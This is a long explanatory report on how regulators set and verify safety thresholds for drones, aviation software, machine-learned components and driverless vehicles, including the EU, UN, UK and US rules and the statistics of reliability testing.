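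An operator planning to fly a delivery drone 2.5 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, over a suburb of up to 5,000 people per square kilometre first looks up the ground risk class. This depends on size, speed and population density, and here it is 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each class represents roughly a tenfold difference in risk. The class drops to 5 if the drone is unlikely to break through a roof and most people below are indoors. A parachute that softens the impact can lower it further, to 4.

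The operator then rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft in classes from a to d. Suppose this flight falls in class b, where such encounters are unlikely but possible. A table combines ground class 4 and air class b into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) of III, on a scale from I to VI. Without the parachute, the same flight would be SAIL IV.

The SAIL represents the level of confidence that the operation will remain under control. EASA describes it as "not quantitative", but *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper on drones that escape their flight area, gives the assumed rate of losing control at each level as 10 to the power of minus the SAIL per flight hour. A SAIL II operation should therefore lose control less than once in 100 flight hours. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, which range from crew training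 to maintenance to protection against bad weather. The table counts the objectives at each degree of strictness, and the last number is how many the operator need not demonstrate to the authority.

| SAIL | Loss of control, less than | Objectives at high / medium / low / not required | Evidence for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 0 / 0 / 8 / 9 | Designer's statement |
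| II | 1 in 100 hours | 0 / 1 / 10 / 6 | Designer's statement |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 / 9 / 6 / 1 | Designer's statement |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 4 / 13 / 0 / 0 | EASA design verification report |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 15 / 2 / 0 / 0 | EASA type certificate |
| VI | 1 in a million hours | 17 / 0 / 0 / 0 | EASA type certificate |

"High", "medium" and "low" here refer to robustness, which combines integrity with assurance. Integrity is how much a measure reduces the risk, and assurance is how certain it is that the measure does so. At low assurance, the applicant declares that the measure works. At medium assurance, the applicant also supplies the evidence, unless it followed a method that EASA has published. At high assurance, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. Robustness is the lower of the two grades, so a high-integrity parachute has low robustness if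 the operator has only declared that it works. Under SORA, a low-robustness parachute does not reduce the ground risk, so the drone over the suburb stays at SAIL IV.

This rule keeps an applicant from making up for weak evidence with a bold claim, which the arithmetic of doubt also shows to be a mistake. It also helps applicants with strong evidence. If EASA itself verifies the parachute, the ground class falls by two instead of one, from 5 to 3, and the operation drops to SAIL II, where the operator has far less to prove about everything else.

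The drone must also stay out of the neighbouring area. EASA measures that area by how far the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, here 5.4 kilometres. In EASA's example of a drone of this size and speed at SAIL III, the lowest grade of containment is enough if there are no very large crowds nearby.

Up to SAIL III, designers can also demonstrate a drone's reliability through flight tests. For 95% confidence, EASA requires at least 30 failure-free test hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. These figures match the statistical "rule of three", which EASA cites in a footnote. Under this rule, a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three divided by the number of hours. For SAIL III, that is one failure per 1,000 hours, the rate assumed for that level. The same calculation gives the rates assumed for SAIL I and II.

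EASA considers this route infeasible from SAIL IV upwards. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* extends it to SAIL IV with 30,000 flight hours, a figure that again follows the rule. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would reach that total in just over a year, so "infeasible" is partly a judgement about what companies can afford.

The flight hours are also a pass-or-fail test. One loss of control during the campaign invalidates the assumption behind the calculation, and the tests count only if they cover the operator's whole range of conditions with the same procedures, maintenance and configuration. In an induced-failure test, the designer deliberately causes a failure, and the drone passes if it stays under control and within its area. Authorities had not agreed how to run such tests when EASA adopted version 2.5, so operators can only propose them case by case.

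The 95% confidence level applies only to the rate of loss of control, which is one part of the safety claim. A commenter in EASA's public consultation pointed out that a SAIL III operation should have about 1,000 losses of control for every death. At one loss of control per 1,000 hours, that gives the limit of one death per million hours. Test flights support the loss-of-control rate, but the number of deaths per loss comes from a model of how many people are outdoors and how large an area a falling drone hits. The 95% confidence level does not cover an error in that number. From SAIL I to SAIL III, SORA requires a lower failure rate and more outside checking as the risk rises, but the confidence level stays at 95%.

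SORA also leaves a good deal to the authority. EASA warns against using it as a checklist, and officials can raise the air risk class if local traffic is heavier than the general scheme assumes. In June 2026, EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, published guidelines for the objectives at SAIL III and IV that do not concern the drone's design. According to EUROCAE (2026), no practical guidance for these had existed before. For years, then, an operator could know which objectives needed medium robustness but not what evidence would satisfy the authority.

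### Whether the rigour delivers the rate

Industrial plants, airliners and railways all have a target rate and a list of prescribed work, but nobody has shown that doing the work makes software reach the rate. Ladkin and Littlewood point to this gap in IEC 61508, which gives a safety function a reliability requirement and recommends development methods for its software, but does not require anyone to demonstrate how reliable the software is. The function can't meet its target unless the software does. They think such a demonstration should be routine, but they knew of very few cases where assessors had received an adequate one.

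DO-178C has the same gap. Its highest level, A, applies to software that could cause a catastrophic failure, and the next, B, to software that could cause a hazardous one. Catastrophic failures must be a hundred times rarer than hazardous ones, but level A has only two more objectives than level B. One requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The other covers machine code that the compiler added without a counterpart in the source code. Level A also requires independent verification of twelve more objectives. These additions are sensible, but they are very unlikely to make software exactly a hundred times more reliable.

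A related complaint is that prescribed rigour excludes other good evidence. *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, Standish's 2020 thesis sponsored by Dstl, says the traditional method judges a development process against set objectives and treats compliance as grounds for confidence. If approvers accept only evidence about the process, they may have to reject some technical solutions. Standish built a tool for combining other kinds of evidence, applied it to defence case studies and concluded that a varied set could match full process compliance. Accepting such evidence would help a supplier with a long, clean operating record and poor paperwork. But the thesis uses compliance as its benchmark, so it does not show how reliable compliant software is.

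The main reply, made by Bloomfield and Rushby, is that commercial aircraft do get certified and that their safety record justifies how regulators do it. They explain that this approach might work because examining the design and construction gives engineers reason to believe the software has few or no faults. A feasible amount of testing can then support a much stronger claim than it could if nothing were known about the software.

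The record, though impressive, can't confirm that a particular function meets its target. By Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, even a very successful aircraft type flies only about 1.5 billion hours in its lifetime. If a function never failed catastrophically in that time, the rule of three would put its failure rate below two per billion hours at 95% confidence, a bound twice the target. That evidence would be complete only at the end of the type's service life, but the approver needs an answer before the first passenger flight.

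The record also reflects much more than software objectives. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators examine them, and regulators order corrections or ground a fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. They also list the 737 MAX among accidents in which the parts may all have worked as specified but the specification may have been wrong. Checking code against requirements gives little protection against errors in the requirements.

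The service record is therefore good evidence for the whole regime of redundancy, rigour, reporting and repair, applied to conventional software in familiar roles. It is much weaker evidence that a particular set of objectives produces a particular failure rate. An approver who applies the same objectives to a different kind of software, or to a system without a pilot, cannot rely on that record.

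### Learned components

DO-178C relies on written requirements, which a machine-learned component partly lacks, and on tests that exercise the code. A neural network's code is short and repetitive, mostly multiplication and addition, and its behaviour depends on numbers set during training. A handful of images may run every line without showing whether the network recognises a cyclist at dusk. A developer could therefore meet almost all the objectives for testing the code and still learn very little about the component's safety.

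IEC 61508 has a similar problem, because its prescribed methods also start from written requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand machine learning as well as conventional assurance requires. In nuclear power, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, found that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that its guidance would need interpretation and further reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning. The principles alone may therefore not give an inspector a basis for accepting or refusing a neural network.

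Thresholds that don't depend on how a system works inside carry over better to systems with learned components. A drone with learned navigation can fly its 3,000 hours like any other, and the rule of three applies in the same way. But a retrained network is a different configuration, and the designer must confirm that the change doesn't undermine the earlier tests, which is hard without understanding what the retraining changed. The condition about identical inputs is also harder to meet for a component that reads camera images of streets than for one that reads a pressure gauge. In the EU this route ends at SAIL III, and riskier operations depend more heavily on evidence about the design.

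Engineers can also rely less on the learned component, as the regulators did with the software at Sizewell B. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding it with simpler, conventionally built guards, so that the overall safety claim needs only weak assumptions about the learned component. SORA allows this. One of EASA's examples of containment is an independent device that ends the flight when the drone leaves its permitted volume, and that device needs only the drone's position. A driverless car is harder to guard because the guard would have to detect other road users, which would probably also require machine learning.

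Aviation regulators have started to write rules specifically for machine-learning components. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Like DO-178C, it sets more objectives for more critical functions. New objectives cover the choice of training data, the training process and how well the model performs on data outside its training set. EASA's first formal proposal was open for public comment from November 2025 to February 2026.

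The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not give applicants a threshold to meet. It separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service, and the FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and build on experience. EASA's objectives are more concrete. Like DO-178C, they prescribe rigour, but they lack the decades of service that support that standard. A company that wants to put a neural network in an airliner has to agree with the authority, project by project, on what evidence will be enough.

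## How much of the threshold do the rules for driverless vehicles set?

Driverless cars and buses use machine learning for jobs as basic as recognising a pedestrian, so they face the same gap that aviation regulators are trying to close. The European Union nevertheless has a law for approving such vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Once a national authority approves a design, the manufacturer can sell vehicles of that type across the Union, although member states still control where they may run. The law sets some thresholds to a hundredth of a second, but it only suggests a figure for the overall risk, in a footnote.

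### Cut-ins

The most exact threshold applies when another vehicle cuts in ahead of the automated one. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than the value in the table when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane. Time to collision is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

| Closing speed | Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers | Other vehicles |
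|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.74 s | 0.48 s |
| 20 km/h | 1.32 s | 0.71 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.90 s | 0.94 s |
| 40 km/h | 2.47 s | 1.18 s |
| 50 km/h | 3.05 s | 1.41 s |
| 60 km/h | 3.63 s | 1.64 s |

The values follow from a formula for stopping in time:

time to collision = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the strongest braking, ρ the time the system needs to start braking and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car, the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s² that starts within 0.1 seconds and reaches full force 0.3 seconds later. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the result is 0.69 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of just under 8 metres.

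For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², and the gap doubles to almost 16 metres. A car must therefore avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in 10 metres ahead at that closing speed, but a bus need not. The rule allows some collisions outside the bus so that people inside are not thrown to the floor. In normal driving, 2.4 m/s² is also the general limit for vehicles with standing passengers. The Gothenburg bus averaged about 2.6 m/s² in its sudden stop, slightly over that limit, though an emergency can justify exceeding it.

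No human driver could be expected to meet these values. A driver who took one second to start braking would need 1.84 seconds in the 30 km/h example, about twice what the car is allowed.

The regulation sets requirements for several other encounters in the same way. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hid the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. When the vehicle turns into a road where others have priority, an approaching driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds must never need to brake harder than 3 m/s².

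Even these values set only part of the threshold. The cut-in values apply only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A manufacturer may also depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own metrics and assumptions, shows that they leave the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from service. Each value also describes a single encounter, so a bus that avoids the collision once at exactly the required gap might still fail one time in a hundred.

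### One death in ten million hours

Vehicles will also crash in situations that no listed scenario covers. The regulation judges this residual risk against human driving, defining "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures in cars, defines it much more loosely, as risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances.

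The European comparison resembles the French GAME principle, but it leaves less room for offsetting one danger against another. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A robotaxi that prevented many rear-end collisions but hit more cyclists at junctions would fail.

The manufacturer, not the authority, defines the acceptance criteria. It must take into account any available data on accidents, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for market launch. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running twelve hours a day, would meet this criterion with about one death every eighteen months. To confirm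 that rate at 95% confidence from driving alone, the same fleet would have to run for more than four and a half years without a death.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains how manufacturers might choose their criteria. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published this non-binding guidance after discussions with an expert group. The guidance confirms that the regulation prescribes no criterion, metric or method. A manufacturer may base its criterion on deaths, injuries, collisions or impact energy, measured per hour, per kilometre or per trip, or may use a qualitative criterion.

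The choice of metric can change how strict the criterion is. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle that averages 15 km/h, but only 1.7 for a vehicle that averages 60 km/h. A manufacturer free to choose the unit can therefore choose the one that gives its vehicle the easier limit, though it must justify the link between the data and the criterion.

The manufacturer also chooses which human-driven service to compare the vehicle with. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest buses for a shuttle, taxis for a robotaxi, trucks for hub-to-hub freight and ordinary parking for valet parking. Accident records for these services may be biased, because authorities define accidents differently and some accidents go unreported. Detailed data for a particular town may not exist. In that case, the manufacturer can propose assumptions based on expert judgement. If no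 service is truly comparable, the manufacturer does not have to use the data.

A further difficulty is that accident totals include crashes caused by drunk, reckless and distracted drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause 100 serious crashes per billion kilometres, and that such drivers cause 40 of these while covering a tenth of the distance. The other drivers then cause 60 crashes in 900 million kilometres, or about 67 per billion. A vehicle with 80 serious crashes per billion kilometres would crash less often than the average driver but about 20% more often than a careful one.

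Ciuffo and colleagues point out that the data behind the footnote's 10⁻⁷ figure do not separate out competent and careful drivers, although the clause the footnote belongs to calls for manufacturers to consider such drivers where data exist. A manufacturer that simply adopted the figure might therefore not comply with the clause. The guidance says that a manufacturer "could" set a more ambitious threshold to make up for such gaps, and that tightening the criterion over time may be good practice because society is less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles, but neither is required.

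Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to show that a vehicle meets its criterion. A manufacturer can simulate many variations of each scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. It can replay recordings of whole trips with the current software and estimate how many collisions would have happened. Or it can test on real roads and split the target into parts. For example, if a collision happens only when a camera and a laser scanner both miss a pedestrian, and each misses one in 10,000, then both miss one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. Fog could make them dependent. If the scanner fails in one of every hundred cases where the camera does, both miss one in a million, a hundred times as many.

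### What satisfies the authority

The regulation treats the residual risk as acceptable once the manufacturer has supplied evidence "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority". The authority first audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the processes, training and tools the company uses to manage safety from design to scrapping. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, and no vehicle can be approved without one.

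The authority then reads the safety documentation and makes spot checks. Its staff assess whether the argument is understandable and logical, whether the design matches the documents, and whether the manufacturer's validation plans are robust enough, for example in covering a reasonable range of scenarios. They also test selected functions on a track, watch the vehicle in real traffic, and simulate faults in individual units to see how the system reacts. Simulation may support these tests but cannot replace the physical ones that the regulation prescribes.

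The regulation gives no values for "reasonable" or "robust enough". The application form has an entry for the uncertainty of the validation results, but there is no maximum. The regulation sets the required level of safety through a comparison, some exact manoeuvres and an indicative number, but mostly leaves the approver to decide how sure to be that the vehicle meets it. SORA, the scheme for drones, at least grades the assurance behind each measure. A European vehicle authority has to decide for itself how much more evidence a bus in city traffic needs than a truck on an empty road between two depots. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life.

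### A stricter rule for car parks

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space and back. The regulation also adds technical requirements. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and instead of following the cut-in table, it must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path.

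Such a rule is feasible because the speeds are low, and it would not work on a motorway. With the braking assumed for the cut-in table, a car stops in just under 8 metres from 30 km/h and in about 1.3 metres from 10 km/h. The car can meet the requirement by slowing down wherever a person might step out closer than its stopping distance.

The rule for valet parking also changes who sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. The approval authority sets them, based on the regulation's requirements and scenarios. The tests include placing an object in the car's path at eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The authority can add conditions and further scenarios.

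The manufacturer, however, specifies a crucial input, the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. It also specifies the safety distance and the maximum speed. If it declares an object the size of a standing six-year-old, a car could pass every basic test without being tested with a seated toddler. An attentive authority would notice and ask for more, but this depends on its judgement. Two national authorities could also set different pass marks for similar cars, and drivers across the Union could then buy either car.

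### What the engineering standards settle

A manufacturer that must write its own acceptance criteria will usually turn to the industry's standards, of which three matter most. One of these, ISO 26262, is the automotive counterpart of IEC 61508. Under it, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily a driver or anyone else could prevent that harm. Together, the grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D.

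The third grade assumes in most cars that a driver can intervene. If a fault could kill someone in everyday traffic but nearly every driver could easily control it, the function needs ASIL B. Take the driver away and the same fault may be uncontrollable, which makes it ASIL D. The level then fixes targets for random hardware failures:

| Level | Dangerous hardware failures per hour | Share of single-fault risk that safeguards must cover |
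|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | no target | no target |
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | 90% (recommended) |
| ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ | 97% |
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | 99% |

Engineers may instead derive the failure rate from field data on similar, well-trusted designs. Software has no target failure rate. As in IEC 61508, the level determines which methods engineers should use and how independent the people who check the work must be. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the industry body limited its first guidelines on safety arguments, in 2019, to the case that ISO 26262 requires, and later widened its work because companies were developing highly automated vehicles.

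ISO 26262 does not cover most of what worries people about driverless vehicles, since a vehicle can hit a pedestrian while every component works as designed. Ciuffo and colleagues consider the evaluation of hardware failures well established. For design insufficiencies, they recommend combining numbers with qualitative argument because quantitative methods are limited.

ISO 21448 covers these insufficiencies. Under it, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion and derives a validation target, which is the amount of testing or analysis that would show the criterion is met. In an example with invented figures, a company accepts one injury per 10 million kilometres from needless hard braking, the hazard that the Gothenburg collision brought to attention, and estimates that one such stop in a hundred injures somebody. It can then tolerate one needless hard stop per 100,000 kilometres, and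 driving 300,000 kilometres without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

The standard gives the structure of this calculation but not the tolerable injury rate or the confidence level. The estimated share of needless stops that injure someone matters just as much. If that share is one in twenty rather than the assumed one in a hundred, as might happen on a street full of trams, a vehicle that only just met the target would injure five times as many people as the company had accepted.

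UL 4600, published by the American standards organisation UL in 2020, covers the safety case for products that operate without a human driver. It lists many topics that the case must address or explain leaving out, from sensor failures to people who misuse the vehicle. An independent assessor checks the case, and after launch the company must track indicators that would show whether the case's assumptions hold. The standard requires a thorough case but sets no pass mark for risk and no minimum number of test miles, and a company can conform with a modest safety goal if it states the goal and argues for it.

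### The United Nations regulations of June 2026

The safety case is also central to the rules that governments agreed through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts with harmonised technical content because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries, such as EU members and Japan, that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is open to a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes Regulation 26 as a template that each country must decide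 whether to put into its own law.

The global technical regulation passed on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted for it, among them the EU, China, Russia, Britain and the United States, and UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records three abstentions, by Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives the parties to UN Regulation 185 six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. In early December 2026 it was legally still a draft, although few people expected that many objections.

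Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that can hand control back to a driver. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* summarises the benchmark as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. The manufacturer needs an effective safety management system and a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world driving. An approval authority or another assessor reviews both, and the manufacturer keeps monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service.

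In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This was a reasonable choice because a list of fixed tests covers only the situations that somebody wrote down, and a company can tune its software to pass them. The requirements also had to suit both countries with type approval and countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Carmakers and their suppliers welcomed the flexibility to innovate. However, much more then depends on the person who reads the safety case.

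In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an amendment to the entry on the competent and careful driver treats that driver as a general, technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, with allowance for national differences. One manufacturer might compare the system's crash rate with that of a selected group of drivers, another might check whether the system behaves as a careful driver would, and a third might do both. No approach is presumed better than another. Since a system could look good by one method and poor by another, the assessor also has to judge the manufacturer's choice of method.

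GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises drafts from April and May 2026 that address the meaning of "sufficient". For tests of how a vehicle falls back to a safe state, one proposal defined it by the scope of the tests. It encouraged the manufacturer to justify its choice and number of scenarios, and removed earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. By contrast, a proposal on tests with human participants encouraged companies to supply calculations behind the number of people they used. A third proposal said that no single measure is enough to judge whether testing covered enough, and listed four: coverage of operating environments, of the driving skills the system needs, of types of scenario and of compliance with the rules of the road.

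Assessors can run confirmatory tests of their own. The draft guidance lets them use simulation and choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. A few such tests can expose a badly wrong claim in the safety case but provide little evidence about rare failures, so they check honesty and competence more than they measure safety.

In September 2026, British officials reported in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs that some requirements in UN Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. They asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, each authority must devise its own check, and those checks will probably differ.

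This matters more under mutual recognition, because many countries then accept a vehicle on one country's judgement. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the rules on assessors' competence also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that these end-to-end systems reduce the need for detailed maps but make it hard to see why the vehicle acted as it did, or to find the cause of an accident. The draft guidance calls for a root-cause analysis whenever the system is in a collision during testing. If the system contributed to the crash, then before approval the manufacturer must show that it has dealt with the causes. Retraining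 a single large model might remove the failure without anyone knowing its cause, and an assessor would have to decide whether that is good enough. Japan proposed to identify the issues first and consider amendments later. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage their data and models, which would make approval rely more on company processes.

Governments sent a full guidance document to the World Forum's session of 16–20 November 2026. They also set up a workshop, which first met on 15 October, to compare how authorities apply the rules. According to UNECE, China's representative said in January that its national regulation would add further and more detailed provisions to the shared draft.

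### Great Britain's careful and competent driver

Great Britain set a similar benchmark in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the act, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring or controlling it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The act leaves what counts as acceptable to a statement of safety principles that ministers must prepare. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall than Britain would have without the vehicles.

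The standard of the competent and careful driver did not win a majority in the Law Commission's consultation, but lawyers and police officers have long experience of applying it, because British courts already convict people of careless driving when their driving falls below it. They apply it to single acts after the event, whereas an approver has to judge in advance how a vehicle will behave over millions of kilometres. No court has had to say how often a competent and careful driver may make a mistake.

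The government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026. They describe how the vehicles should behave and contain no numerical targets. An inspector can apply them while watching a test drive, since a person can usually recognise a vehicle that crowds a cyclist or creeps through a red light. They also avoid relying on an average, which can hide a danger to one group of road users. But every driver breaks a behavioural rule occasionally. Suppose one vehicle leaves a cyclist too little room once in every thousand overtakes, and another does so once in every hundred thousand. Both have breached the principle, which does not by itself show which of them an approver should accept.

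A number could settle the threshold, though it would have the same problems as the European footnote, such as poor data and a dispute over the right unit. A behavioural principle could instead work alongside a target rate for breaches, which the approver might set differently for a motorway and a school street. Without a numerical target, the threshold will emerge from the first approvals, and later applicants can learn from those only if the authority explains its reasons. The principles were still in draft after the consultation opened, and the government had earlier aimed to have the act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

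### The United States

No US federal rule sets a safety threshold for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no official approves a vehicle before sale. Those standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and were written for vehicles with human drivers. *Technical Translation Research* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, describes a project on how 81 of them apply to unconventional designs. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption, and *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a list kept by AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, includes one for the robotaxi company Zoox. Such an exemption concerns the vehicle's equipment and does not mean that NHTSA has judged how well the software drives.

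NHTSA voted for the global technical regulation as part of the American delegation, after asking for public comment on the draft partly to inform possible domestic action (NHTSA, 2026). It is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the update is unlikely to lead to binding requirements soon.

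States decide who may drive on their roads, and California has the best-known permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Under the rules the department adopted in 2018, a company applying to test without a driver had to certify that it had tested the vehicle under controlled conditions resembling the vehicle's operational design domain. It also needed a communication link to the vehicle and a plan for dealing with the police and fire services. To deploy commercially, it had to certify that it was satisfied, based on its own tests, that the vehicles were safe for public roads.

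The officials could question the application and refuse it, but the company set the threshold in that certificate itself, which is one reason firms such as Waymo have written their own criteria for going driverless. In April 2025 the department proposed stricter requirements, including a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash would show with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. A human driver with that crash rate would have a serious crash more than once every two years.

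## How much confidence can testing give before approval?

The 50,000 test miles that California proposed would prove little about safety because serious crashes are rare, and a mediocre vehicle will usually get through a short test without one. A simple formula gives the test length needed to detect such a vehicle.

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). At one failure in ten million hours, the system has a 99% chance of getting through 100,000 hours, so a clean test of that length is hardly evidence that the rate is any lower. The tester needs a test so long that a system failing at the highest tolerable rate would probably not get through it. Confidence C means that such a system would pass with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives the required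 number of failure-free hours:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The European Union's suggested limit on deaths is 10⁻⁷ per hour. For that limit, the formula gives about 23 million hours of testing at 90% confidence, 30 million at 95% and 46 million at 99%. The 95% and 99% figures are the same as for a SIL 3 safety function. The rule of three comes from the same formula, since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, or about 3. A company with 100 test vehicles on the road twelve hours a day would need 68 years to drive 30 million hours.

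The 95% means that a system right at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. The probability that a passing system is below the limit also depends on what the approver had reason to believe before the test. If 99 of every 100 systems that companies submitted were just over the limit, about five of those 99 would pass, along with at most one that is below the limit.

A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. Even a system that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

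### What one failure does to the claim

If one failure occurs during the 30 million hours and the tester doesn't change the system, confidence in the 10⁻⁷ claim drops from 95% to 80%. A tester can plan for this by deciding in advance to allow some failures and testing for longer. The table shows how many million hours of testing are needed to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| Failures allowed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
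|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 | 39 | 47 | 66 |
| 2 | 53 | 63 | 84 |

The tester has to choose how many failures to allow before the test starts. Someone who planned for no failures, saw one and then extended the test to 47 million hours could claim only about 92% confidence, because a system with a failure rate at the limit would have had two chances to pass.

In practice, a fault that has killed someone is always repaired. However, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

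One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and make it pass the whole original test again. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) showed that this is not always the cautious choice. Restarting gives no credit for the failure-free hours before the failure, but it also ignores the evidence that the developer's methods let a dangerous fault through.

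### The two papers of 1993

Littlewood and Strigini considered software with targets of around one failure in a billion hours. They found that an observer with no prior opinion, after seeing a system run without failure for some period, should expect a 50% chance that it will run without failure for the same period again. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours already run without failure. Anyone who claims much more than this after a short test is relying on prior beliefs.

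In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated test times for a flight system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The system in their example is allowed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the usual airliner target. If the system only just met that limit, testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

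Even if developers fix bugs as they find them and the failure rate keeps falling, testing may take far too long to reach the target. Butler and Finelli projected this trend using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the quickest of the six programs, it would take 45,000 years.

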